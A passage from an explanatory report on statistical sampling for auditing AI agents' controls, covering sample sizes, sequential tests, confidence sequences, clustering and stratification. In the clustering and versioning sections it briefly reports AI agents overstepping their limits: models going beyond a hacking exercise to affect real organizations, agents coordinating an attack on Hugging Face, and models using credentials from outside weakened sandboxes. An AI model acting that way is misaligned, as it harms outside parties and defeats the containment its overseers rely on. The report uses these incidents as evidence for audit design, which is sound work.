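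Many auditors skip the formula and use a rule of thumb based on how often a control operates. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, gives the usual sample sizes as 2 items for a monthly control, 8 for a weekly one and 30 for one that operates daily or more often. According to the company, the reasoning is that a control that worked on every sampled occasion worked every time. Thirty clean items can't show that, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with any deviation rate up to 9.6%, or about 1,900 of the 20,000 transfers.

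Linford & Co, a firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, starts with a sample of 25 items when the population has at least 250. It expands the sample to 40 if it finds one deviation and to 60 if it finds a second. The control fails if there is a third. Each passing result (none in 25, one in 40 or two in 60) would on its own rule out a deviation rate of 10% at 90% confidence. But the plan gives the control three chances to pass. If the true rate is 10%, the control passes at the first stage 7.2% of the time, at the second 4.1% and at the third 0.8%. The total is about 12%, so the plan as a whole provides slightly less than 90% confidence.

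The GAO tells auditors to consult a sampling specialist before extending a failed sample, and not to judge the larger sample by the standard tables. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, two firms said their teams could double a sample after finding a deviation and accept the control if they found no more. A third firm usually didn't extend the sample because it expected to find more deviations.

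These small samples make sense as part of a larger audit. The GAO says it generally uses 90% confidence because auditors also learn about controls from walkthroughs, interviews and direct tests of the accounts. The PCAOB similarly notes that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many interrelated tests. For the same reason, audit sample sizes may not suit other purposes. An attestation about an agent's approval rule may have few other tests behind it, in which case a sample of 25 or 45 has to support the whole conclusion.

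Researchers also use this formula to test AI systems. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a buyer to test a vendor's control program, trained by trial and error, without seeing inside it. A run fails if the program misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. Certifying a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. These numbers are within one of those in the GAO's table.

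They also show that certification takes many more runs when the observed failure rate is close to the limit. If 100 runs fail, certifying the same 5% limit takes 2,275 runs in total, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%. In their experiments, they ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each combination of program and conditions. One program that drove a simulated car failed in 4.59% of episodes under one set of conditions, and they rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.12%. Under another set, it failed in 4.31% and passed with an upper bound of 4.82%.

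GS and colleagues set those upper bounds higher than a single test would require because they were testing each program under about a dozen conditions, and every additional test adds a chance of passing something bad. An attestation that covers several controls has the same problem. If twelve independent controls each failed on 5% of demands, and the auditor tested each with a separate sample of 59, at least one would pass about 45% of the time. The auditor could keep that chance below 5% by dividing α by twelve, which raises each sample to 107.

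### Why population size barely matters

The formula for n doesn't include the population size. If 1% of transfers lack approval, a transfer picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them, whether the company made 20,000 transfers or 20 million.

Population size has a small effect because an auditor doesn't pick the same transfer twice. If the population contains deviations, each clean transfer drawn slightly raises their share of what remains, so a clean sample of a given size is slightly stronger evidence when the population is small. To exclude a 1% rate at 95% confidence, the auditor needs 298 items from a population of 200,000, 296 from 20,000 and 258 from 1,000. The GAO's tables assume a population of more than 5,000 items, and the GAO describes the effect as generally small unless the sample is more than 10% of the population.

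The effect becomes large at the bottom of the table. A rate of 0.01% means two unapproved transfers in 20,000, and the formula gives a sample size of 29,956, more than the number of transfers in the quarter. The calculation for a finite population gives about 15,500, which is more than three-quarters of the transfers, so the auditor might as well read them all.

Some guidance suggests much smaller samples for small populations than this arithmetic supports. HUD OIG suggests at least 20 items for populations of 100 to 199. If 5 of 100 items are bad, a sample of 20 has about a 32% chance of missing all five, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires a sample of 45. The rule of thumb for monthly controls, which is to test two months out of twelve, is weaker still. Even if the control failed in six of the twelve months, an auditor has a 23% chance of finding both tested months clean.

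If a company promises to review a fixed percentage of its runs, the strength of the resulting evidence therefore depends on how many runs it has. Reviewing 1% of 20,000 transfers means checking 200, and if all of them are clean, the company can claim a deviation rate below about 1.5%. With 1,000 transfers, the same percentage gives a sample of 10, which even if clean only supports a claim that the rate is below about 26%.

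Population size does matter if the company cares about the number of failures. To exclude 20 or more unapproved transfers in a quarter with 20,000 transfers, it needs a clean sample of about 2,780. If the business grows to 200,000 transfers, 20 failures is a tenth of the previous rate, and the required sample grows to about 27,800. In both cases the auditor has to read about 14% of the transfers.

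### What the review costs

In practice, the cost of reading trajectories limits how many can be sampled. Audit firms' sample sizes give a rough idea of how much checking firms will pay for. When testing individual transactions and balances, the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues typically used between 1 and 200 items, and mostly between 10 and 100. A sample of 100 with no deviations supports a claim that the deviation rate is below 3%.

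No comparable survey exists for agent trajectories, so the figures below rest on the following assumptions. A person takes ten minutes to review a trajectory and costs $100 an hour, or about $17 per trajectory. A model reads a trajectory of 50,000 tokens at $2 per million tokens, or 10 cents per trajectory. Every sample is clean, and the confidence level is 95%.

| Rate excluded | Trajectories | Human hours | Human cost | Model cost |
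|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 | $1,000 | $6 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 | $5,000 | $30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 | $50,000 | $300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 | $500,000 | $3,000 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 500,000 | $50 million | $300,000 |

On these assumptions, a company can easily afford to have people read enough trajectories to exclude a deviation rate of 1%. Excluding a rate of 0.1% would take one full-time reader the whole quarter, which a bank might consider reasonable for a control over customers' money. The reading time is the least certain input. A trajectory with hundreds of steps could take two hours to read, and excluding a rate of 1% would then take about 600 hours and cost $60,000.

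Time, as well as money, constrains the last row. At 20,000 transfers a quarter, the company would need more than 37 years to make three million, and neither the agent nor the control would stay the same for that long.

If a model can review trajectories for 10 cents each, the company could have it review those behind all 20,000 transfers for $2,000, or all 200,000 trajectories for $20,000. The model's review would then have no sampling error, because it would cover every trajectory in the chosen group. The model would still make mistakes, and the company would have to pay people to review enough of the same trajectories to estimate how often.

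## Passing bad controls and failing good ones

A clean sample of 299 transfers rules out a deviation rate of 1% at 95% confidence. But suppose the approval rule fails on only 0.1% of transfers, a tenth of what the company and its auditor agreed to tolerate. The sample will still contain at least one unapproved transfer about 26% of the time, and the auditor will then reject a control that works well enough.

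### Two errors and two limits

Auditors call the error of accepting a bad control "assessing control risk too low," and manufacturers call it "consumer's risk." The opposite error, rejecting a good control, is "assessing control risk too high" in auditing and "producer's risk" in manufacturing.

When an auditor of financial statements makes a wrong rejection, the PCAOB expects the extra checking that follows to ordinarily lead to the correct conclusion. In an attestation about an agent, the conclusion about the control is the product, and there may be no later check to correct it. The company could lose customers or spend weeks repairing a control that already worked.

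Factories describe a sampling plan by two defect rates. The acceptable quality limit, or AQL, is the highest rate the buyer will routinely put up with, so the plan should nearly always accept lots at that rate. The lot tolerance is a higher rate at which the plan should rarely accept a lot. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, inspectors usually allow a 5% chance of rejecting a lot at the AQL and a 10% chance of accepting one at the lot tolerance. The auditor's tolerable rate corresponds to the lot tolerance, but with a 5% chance of acceptance instead of 10%.

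The blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* suggests setting an acceptance quality limit (AQL) for each kind of agent work, perhaps 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions, and looking up the sample size in the standard tables. For a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an AQL of 1.5%, the US table gives a sample of 125 and allows up to five defects. This plan accepts a lot with 5% defects about 40% of the time. A company that passed such an inspection could therefore truthfully advertise an AQL of 1.5% without having shown that its defect rate was near that low.

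### The operating characteristic curve

An operating characteristic curve plots the chance that a sampling plan accepts the control against the control's true deviation rate. Ideally the curve would drop from 100% to zero at the agreed limit, but that requires reading every trajectory. With a sample, the curve slopes down gradually, and a control whose deviation rate falls in the middle of the slope could pass or fail depending on which trajectories are drawn.

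The table gives points on the curves of four plans. Each accepts a control with a 1% deviation rate at most 5% of the time, so they support the same claim. The last column assumes ten minutes per trajectory.

| Sample | Deviations allowed | Accepted if true rate is 0.1% | Accepted if 0.2% | Accepted if 0.5% | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 50 |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 79 |
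| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 105 |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 46% | 129 |

For a control that fails 0.1% of the time, allowing one deviation requires 174 more trajectories and cuts the chance of a wrong rejection from 26% to 8%. Allowing a second requires another 155 and cuts the chance to 2.6%, and allowing a third requires another 145 and cuts it to 0.8%. A control that fails 0.5% of the time is also within the limit, but even the largest of these plans rejects it more than half the time.

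The zero-failure plan is hard to pass even with a good control. To have a 95% chance of passing, the company needs a true rate of about 0.017%, or three unapproved transfers in 20,000. If the plan allows one deviation, the company can have about fifteen and keep the same chance. Since the company bears most of the cost of a wrong rejection, it has good reason to pay for reading the extra trajectories.

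It may still prefer the zero-failure plan for appearances. In 1996 the US Department of Defense adopted MIL-STD-1916, a standard whose sampling plans never allow a defect. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that organisations committed to continuous improvement would not want plans that allow for some level of defects. But a plan that allows three deviations in 773 tests the same limit on the deviation rate as one that allows none in 299, and collects more evidence.

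The sample size depends heavily on the gap between the rate to accept and the rate to reject. In the textbook's example, an inspector who wants to accept a lot of 500 items at 5% defective and usually reject it at 15% needs a sample of 51. Lowering the rejection rate to 8% raises the sample to 226, nearly half the lot.

### Sampling in stages

An inspector can usually identify very good and very bad controls early, so a plan that can stop early reduces the reading. In double sampling, the inspector takes a first sample and draws a second only if the result is unclear. For a lot of 1,000, the textbook compares a single sample of 134 items, with three defects allowed, to a double plan. Under the double plan, the inspector reads 88 items, accepts the lot if there is at most one defect, and rejects it if there are four or more. If there are two or three, the inspector reads another 88 and accepts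 the lot if the two samples together contain at most four defects.

Both plans accept a lot in which 5% of the items are defective just under 8% of the time, and the double plan is slightly less likely to reject a good lot. If 1% of the items are defective, the double plan requires about 106 items on average. According to the textbook, double sampling is impractical when each test is slow, as with food samples that take days to culture. An agent's trajectories are already recorded, so the auditor can draw the second sample the same afternoon.

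Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, extends this idea by allowing a decision after every item. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a good control, with a deviation rate of 0.1%, from a bad one, with a rate of 1%. The auditor keeps a running ratio, starting at 1, of how probable the results so far would be under each rate.

- A clean trajectory has probability 0.999 under the good rate and 0.990 under the bad one, so it multiplies the ratio by about 1.009.
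- A deviation is ten times as probable under the bad rate, so it divides the ratio by ten.
- The auditor accepts the control when the ratio reaches 20, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20, and otherwise reads another trajectory.

These limits keep the probability of each type of error to at most 5%. With no deviations, the auditor accepts the control after 332 trajectories. One deviation delays acceptance by about 254 clean trajectories, and the auditor rejects the control if a second occurs within the first 179 trajectories.

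On average, this test takes about 420 trajectories if the true rate is 0.1% and 250 if it is 1%. A fixed sample with similar error risks takes 628. If the true rate is 0.5%, the average rises to about 500 because the results don't clearly favor passing or failing the control. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, likewise notes that the savings from early stopping depend on how difficult the case is. For a perfect control, this test saves nothing over the zero-failure plan, which would pass it after 299 trajectories.

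*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to regression testing, which checks whether a change has made an agent worse. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. If the agent must succeed on at least 85% of runs and succeeds on 45 of 50, the verdict is inconclusive because the confidence interval around 90% extends below 85%. The same success rate is still inconclusive over 100 runs but passes over 200.

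Bhardwaj's main example tests whether an agent's success rate is still 90% or has dropped to 80%. He says a fixed-sample test needs 109 runs, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped. His own formulas give about 54 in both cases, so the saving when the rate has dropped looks overstated, though halving the number of runs would still be valuable.

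Bhardwaj also ran the test on agents built on four models, which handled shopping, customer support and coding tasks. Sequential testing took 22 runs, compared with 100 for the fixed plan. But every run succeeded, so the test stopped at essentially the same point each time, and the experiment shows only how quickly it passes an agent that never fails. Both methods had zero measured power to detect a decline in success because there was none to detect. He says that experiments with deliberately worsened agents are in preparation, and these would be a much better guide for auditors.

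### Stopping when the result looks good

Unlike a fixed-size test, Wald's test allows early stopping because its limits account for it. Suppose an auditor using a fixed-size test starts with the zero-failure sample of 299 and finds one deviation. According to the table, 473 trajectories with one deviation would also be enough, so the auditor reads 174 more. If another deviation turns up, the auditor extends the sample to 628, and then to 773 if necessary.

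Each of those plans has a 5% chance of accepting a control with a 1% deviation rate. But the control now has four chances to pass, and it passes at one of them about 11% of the time. That percentage rises with more checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who checks an ordinary significance test continuously is certain to get a false positive eventually.

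A confidence sequence fixes this problem. An ordinary 95% bound is correct 95% of the time at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them are correct. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the bound stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops sampling. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid.

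An auditor can build a confidence sequence by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and bets that trajectories will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the deviation rate were exactly 1%. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the auditor can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the stake ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. So if the stake reaches $20, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Wald's ratio is a bet of this kind. To get a full confidence sequence, the auditor bets against every possible rate at once and discards each rate whose bet reaches $20.

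With this guarantee, the auditor needs only 33 more clean trajectories (332 instead of 299) and can check the results after each one, stop when the budget runs out, or continue if the result is unclear.

An auditor usually samples from a fixed list, such as the quarter's 20,000 transfers, without reading any item twice. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built confidence sequences for this kind of sampling. They wanted to decide whether any of several edited versions of a program beat the current one on a fixed set of tasks, so they put the tasks in random order and read scores until the answer was settled. In six recorded runs in which a model rewrote its own instructions, their best method needed only 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decisions. An auditor looking for rare failures shouldn't expect the same percentage, but can use the same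 procedure by shuffling the ledger and then reading from the top.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes the Bayesian case that a conclusion should depend only on the prior and the data, not on the stopping rule. That is reasonable for an auditor who trusts the prior, but customers reading reports from many companies also care how often the procedure passes bad controls, which the stopping rule affects. A company that can influence when the auditor stops has an incentive to choose a moment when the results look good.

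An auditor who can stop at any time still needs a random sample of trajectories to support a claim about the quarter's deviation rate. Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose cases adaptively, to find groups on which an AI system does badly. With perfect knowledge of where the weak group was, their test found it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. But they point out that such a search can't estimate average performance, because its cases are chosen to be difficult, and that passing a weak search doesn't show that a system is robust.

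### Trying again until it passes

A company whose control fails may ask for another sample. A control with a 5% deviation rate passes a 59-item zero-failure test about 4.8% of the time. With five independent attempts, it passes at least one about 22% of the time, and with twenty, it is more likely than not to pass at least one.

The company could privately draw samples until one passed and show the auditor only that one, and nothing in it would look wrong. Cost used to discourage this. At $1,000 per sample for human readers, twenty attempts came to $20,000. If a model reads the trajectories for 10 cents each, twenty attempts cost about $120. An attestation is therefore much stronger if the auditor draws the sample and reports every attempt.

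Repeated attempts can be legitimate if the auditor plans for them. The auditor can, for example, divide the 5% risk equally among five attempts, so that each has a 1% risk and needs 90 clean trajectories. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the auditor can halve the risk each time, using 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so the total risk never exceeds 5%. The first three attempts then need 72, 86 and 99 clean trajectories, and each later attempt needs 13 or 14 more than the one before. Wang and colleagues use the same principle to keep one overall error level across many rounds.

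Retesting a repaired control is different from retrying an unchanged one, because the repair justifies a new test. The new sample supports a claim only about the period after the repair.

### Certifying many controls at once

An auditor who tests twelve controls can divide the 5% risk by twelve, as with repeated attempts. Bhardwaj uses a refinement, the Holm correction, which applies the strictest standard to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others.

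A correction makes sense if the auditor's report lists a separate verdict on each control, because customers may rely on any one of them. No correction is necessary if the auditor issues a single conclusion that all twelve controls work, and only when all twelve pass. That conclusion can be wrong only if a bad control passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The company faces the opposite problem, that good controls can fail the test. Suppose all twelve controls are good, each failing on 0.1% of demands, and the auditor tests each with a separate zero-failure sample of 299. If the results are independent, the chance that all twelve pass is under 3%. Using samples of 773 and allowing up to three deviations in each raises that chance to about 91%. Dividing the 5% risk of passing a bad control by twelve, while still allowing no deviations, lowers it further, because each sample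 grows to 546 and each good control then fails its test 42% of the time. A company that wants one certificate for a long list of controls needs larger samples that allow some deviations, or whether it gets the certificate will depend mostly on luck.

### Track records and switching rules

Factories save on inspection by taking a supplier's history into account. Under a switching rule, the inspector moves to a stricter plan after poor results and a lighter one after good results. In the simplest scheme in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector always takes 20 items, allowing one defect under the normal plan and none under the tightened plan. The inspector switches to the tightened plan after rejecting a lot and returns to the normal plan after accepting one.

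If a supplier's goods are steadily 8% defective, the normal plan alone accepts about 52% of lots. The switching scheme accepts about 28% in the long run, while still accepting about 92% of lots that are 2% defective. A single plan would need roughly 45 items per lot to do as well.

The improvement comes entirely from the supplier's consistency. When a good supplier suddenly turns bad, the inspector is still using the normal plan, so the first bad lot has a 52% chance of passing. That mistake is tolerable for a factory that receives a lot every day, but not for an auditor who reports once a quarter, because the auditor's first bad lot contains three months of transfers.

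Agents are also less consistent than most suppliers. The textbook recommends switching schemes for a continuing stream of lots from a trusted supplier, and single plans for isolated lots. A quarter with a new model and new instructions is closer to an isolated lot, even if the agent's name hasn't changed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) similarly notes that when systems keep revising themselves, someone has to check each round's update before keeping it. The international factory standard, ISO 2859-1, awards points for each good lot and resets the score to zero after a setback. If a new model also reset the score, many agents would rarely earn lighter inspection.

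Reducing inspection after success is riskier than tightening it after a failure. Tightening makes sense for any agent because it only adds reading time. Reducing inspection is safe only if the next version behaves like the last. Bhardwaj's method optionally starts Wald's test with credit from earlier runs, but he warns that this preserves the error limits only when the versions have similar success rates. Suppose the auditor starts the ratio at 5 because last quarter went well. The control then needs 154 clean trajectories to pass instead of 332, but if the new version has a 1% deviation rate, its chance of passing could be as high as 25%.

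A company could still use switching rules for weekly checks, with about 1,500 transfers per lot, as long as it returns to full inspection whenever the model, the instructions or the control changes. For the quarterly attestation, Wang and colleagues' method is a safer way to use earlier scores. It predicts the new scores from the earlier ones and bets only on the differences between the predicted and actual scores. If the predictions are poor, the evaluator has to read more, but the error guarantee still holds.

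## When trajectories are neither independent nor alike

Every sample size so far comes from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that none of n trials has a deviation when the deviation rate is p. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the result of another, and that every trial has the same chance p of a deviation.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Suppose the approval check fails on 2% of transfers in April and on none in June, and no failure affects another. The results are independent, but the failure rate isn't constant. Or suppose the agent keeps notes between runs, and a mistaken note that finance has pre-approved a supplier leads it to skip approval on the next forty transfers. If such a note is equally likely to appear at any time, every transfer has the same chance of a deviation in advance, but the deviations aren't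 independent because they occur in groups of forty.

### What random selection repairs

Neither problem affects a claim about a finished quarter, as long as the auditor draws individual transfers at random from the whole ledger. The ledger is then a fixed list, and the chance of picking an unapproved transfer depends only on how many unapproved transfers it contains, not on how they came about or how close together they are. The randomness in the calculation comes from the auditor's draw, so the calculation holds even if the agent behaved unevenly.

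Suppose 200 transfers lacked approval, all on the same day. A random sample of 299 transfers misses all of them about 5% of the time, the same as if they had been spread over the quarter. But an auditor might find it easier to pick two of the 90 days at random and read every transfer on both. At about 222 transfers a day, that is 444 trajectories, about 50% more than the random sample. Sampling this way misses the bad day 98% of the time.

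The PCAOB wants every item to have a chance of selection, ideally by a method that can pick items from the entire period. It also accepts systematic selection, such as every hundredth item from a random starting point. But if the auditor takes every 222nd transfer an agent makes, the sampled transfers fall at roughly the same hour each day and could miss a batch of payments that the agent always makes at night. Shuffling the ledger first avoids this.

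Randomly selecting trajectories from the quarter gives the auditor information about the next quarter only if the two quarters are similar. Random selection also doesn't correct for drawing trajectories in groups rather than individually.

### Where trajectories cluster

Trajectories form a cluster when they share something that could make them fail together. One customer may phrase every request in a way that confuses the agent. A template for paying monthly invoices may omit the approval step for every company that uses it. An early misunderstanding in a session can carry through to each later transfer. A shared memory can spread an error to other customers' runs.

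Real failures do cluster in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. That rate is evidence only about this exercise, and the rate on other tasks could be very different.

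Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had got into outside systems without permission, and found four (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the open internet. Anyone who knew about the misconfiguration would have started with that partner's tests. A rate averaged over all the transcripts would have hidden the connection between the cases.

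Agents can also cause one another's failures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, describes OpenAI agents that used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were on the board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Putting each agent in its own isolated environment therefore doesn't guarantee independent results. An auditor should check for anything that one run can write to and another can read.

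### The design effect

Auditors and testers often sample trajectories in clusters for practical reasons. For example, a company might write 150 difficult transfer requests before launch and run each one 20 times, which gives 3,000 trajectories. But if the agent handles a request properly the first time, it will probably handle it properly again, so later runs of that request add less information than a new request would.

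The design effect measures the loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the variance of an estimate from the clustered sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size, an idea that Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. For clusters of equal size m, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

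where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is zero, runs of the same request are no more alike than runs of different requests. If ρ is one, all runs of a request have the same result. For rare deviations there is a simpler way to picture it. If most requests never fail and a few fail on 30% of their runs, ρ is about 0.3.

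With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Dividing 3,000 by 6.7 gives an effective sample size of about 448. If all 3,000 trajectories are clean, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 0.67%, compared with 0.1% for independent trajectories. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound |
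|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,538 | 0.19% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,034 | 0.29% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 448 | 0.67% |
| 1 | 20 | 150 | 2.0% |

To get the bound back down to 0.1% at a correlation of 0.3, the company would need about 20,000 trajectories, from 1,000 different requests.

These bounds are approximate because the design effect corrects a variance, while a zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no deviations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this use of the design effect a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate deviation rate for each cluster from a beta distribution. For the 3,000 clean trajectories at ρ = 0.3, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.35%. If some requests never fail and the rest fail on 30% of runs, the bound is about 0.6%. The design-effect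 bound is somewhat too cautious here, but every version of the calculation gives a bound at least three times as high as the one that assumes independence.

### Finding the correlation

A clean sample can't show how correlated the deviations are, because it contains none. The auditor has to take ρ from another source, such as earlier failures or published measurements, or assume the worst case and count each cluster as a single trial. In the example, the worst case leaves 150 trials and a bound of 2%.

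*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the social sciences' standard correction for clustered data to language model evaluations. The formula takes the ordinary standard error and adds a term for each pair of results in the same cluster. The term is positive when both results are above the average or both are below it. If results within a cluster are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel. If they are identical, the formula treats the cluster as one observation.

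The correction was large on some real tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and Miller found that its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

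Those figures concern right and wrong answers, which are far more common than safety failures, so the correlation for an approval rule could be quite different. Like the textbook interval, Miller's formula breaks down on a sample with no failures, where it gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals fail on small samples even when the results vary, and finds that a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters does better.

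More recent measurements vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested agents that write to their own memory, using 36 facts with ten runs each. The correlation between runs on the same fact was only 0.077, which gives a design effect of 1.69. A difference between two groups of runs was just significant when the runs were treated as independent, but its confidence interval included zero after the correction. Detecting the difference reliably would take 164 runs per group, compared with 97 under the uncorrected formula.

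Even a tiny correlation can substantially inflate the variance if the clusters are big enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models of neighboring rank on a benchmark with 14 subjects and an average of 859 questions in each. The median correlation was only 0.001, but it gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair of models, whose difference came mostly from particular subjects, the design effect was 31.5. An agent's transfers can also form clusters of this size, for example when thousands use the same template.

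*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to separate differences between tasks from inconsistency on a single task. An erratic agent has a low correlation, so rerunning the same task is informative. If the agent always fails the same few tasks, the correlation is high and the tester learns more by writing new ones.

As the number of runs in a cluster grows, its effective size approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand runs of one request provide no more information about requests in general than 3.3 independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar limit when models rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

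### Choosing and reporting clusters

Reading in clusters can still save time if the auditor has to understand a whole session to judge any part of it. Suppose the first trajectory in a session takes ten minutes and each of the next 19 takes two, because the auditor already knows the background. The whole session then takes 48 minutes. If the correlation is 0.3, it is worth about three independent trajectories, which would take 30 minutes to read separately. If the correlation is 0.05, it is worth about ten, which would take 100 minutes. The auditor should read whole sessions in the second case but not in the first.

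A company that publishes a clean result should report how many clusters it used. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found none that reported the dependence between results. One of them, the model card for Claude 2, reports that 4 of 328 test prompts (about 1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, although it notes that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

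Kaur also warns about testers who adapt as they go. If an expert sends an agent a hundred attacks, each based on the agent's reaction to the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial. Another trial means starting again from scratch, with a different tester or random seed. If five experts each try a hundred attacks this way and every attack fails, the evidence comes from five trials, though each may be a much harder test than an ordinary run.

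### A control that was off for a day

Suppose an engineer disables the approval check by mistake and restores it a day later. If transfers are spread evenly over 90 days, a random sample of 25 transfers includes at least one from that day about 24% of the time, and a sample of 299 does about 96% of the time.

A sample that includes transfers from the day the check was off can still miss the fault. If every transfer that day lacked approval, a single one in the sample would reveal it. But if the agent also has written instructions to get approval and still does so for 99.5% of transfers, only about one of the day's 222 will lack it. A sample of 299 from the quarter's 20,000 has a 1.5% chance of including that one. The auditor would probably read several transfers from that day and find that all of them had approval.

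The auditor can cover every day by drawing at least one transfer from each. Ninety transfers drawn this way always include one from the bad day, while a simple random sample of 90 does so only 63% of the time. The advantage disappears for short outages. If the check was off for one hour, either sample has about a 4% chance of including a transfer from that hour.

A tolerable rate of 5% means the auditor could accept a check that was completely off for four and a half of the 90 days, and even a rate of 1% allows for most of a day. A company that considers this unacceptable needs evidence about the check itself, such as a complete log of configuration changes or a script that attempts a harmless unapproved transfer every hour. The script would test the check 24 times during a day-long outage.

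### Versions as separate strata

Changing the model can alter an agent's behavior more than any configuration mistake. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

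The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these aren't rates for ordinary use, but they show how an average can mislead. If a company saw the same rates in its own work, and used the old model for one month and the new one for two, its average for the quarter would be about 15%. Neither model had that rate, and the average would be a poor guide to the next quarter, when the company would use only the new model.

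The company's own settings matter too. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested Claude models on routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, and recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment reduced this rate by up to 96%, a factor of 25. One of the measures they discuss is describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, so a change to the instructions could matter about as much as a change of model. For sampling purposes, a version should mean the whole combination of model, instructions, tools and control settings.

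The average failure rate can also be low when the latest version is much worse than earlier ones. Suppose the approval rule works perfectly for twelve weeks, and then an update makes it fail on 5% of transfers in the thirteenth. The failure rate for the quarter is about 0.4%, and a random sample of 299 transfers has a 32% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, the auditor would be correct to claim a rate below 1%, even though about 77 unapproved transfers went through in the last week and the company starts the next quarter with a faulty rule.

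In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. For tests of account balances, the PCAOB suggests relatively homogeneous groups and has auditors project each group's results separately before adding them up. Each version of the agent would be a stratum, so the quarter with new instructions on May 10 and a new model on June 2 would have three strata.

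| Version | Its part of a sample of 299 | Upper bound if clean | Sample needed to exclude 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 to May 9 | 128 | 2.3% | 299 |
| May 10 to June 1 | 76 | 3.9% | 299 |
| June 2 to June 30 | 95 | 3.1% | 299 |
| Whole quarter | 299 | 1.0% | 897 in total |

If the auditor divides 299 trajectories among the versions in proportion to their transfers, the clean sample still supports a 1% bound for the quarter as a whole, without any extra trajectories. Making a separate claim about each version requires 299 trajectories from each, or 897 in total, which take about 150 hours to read. If the auditor also wants at most a 5% chance of passing any bad version, each version needs 408 trajectories, for a total of 1,224. Splitting each version again by phone app and call centre would take up to 1,794 trajectories, even without that added requirement.

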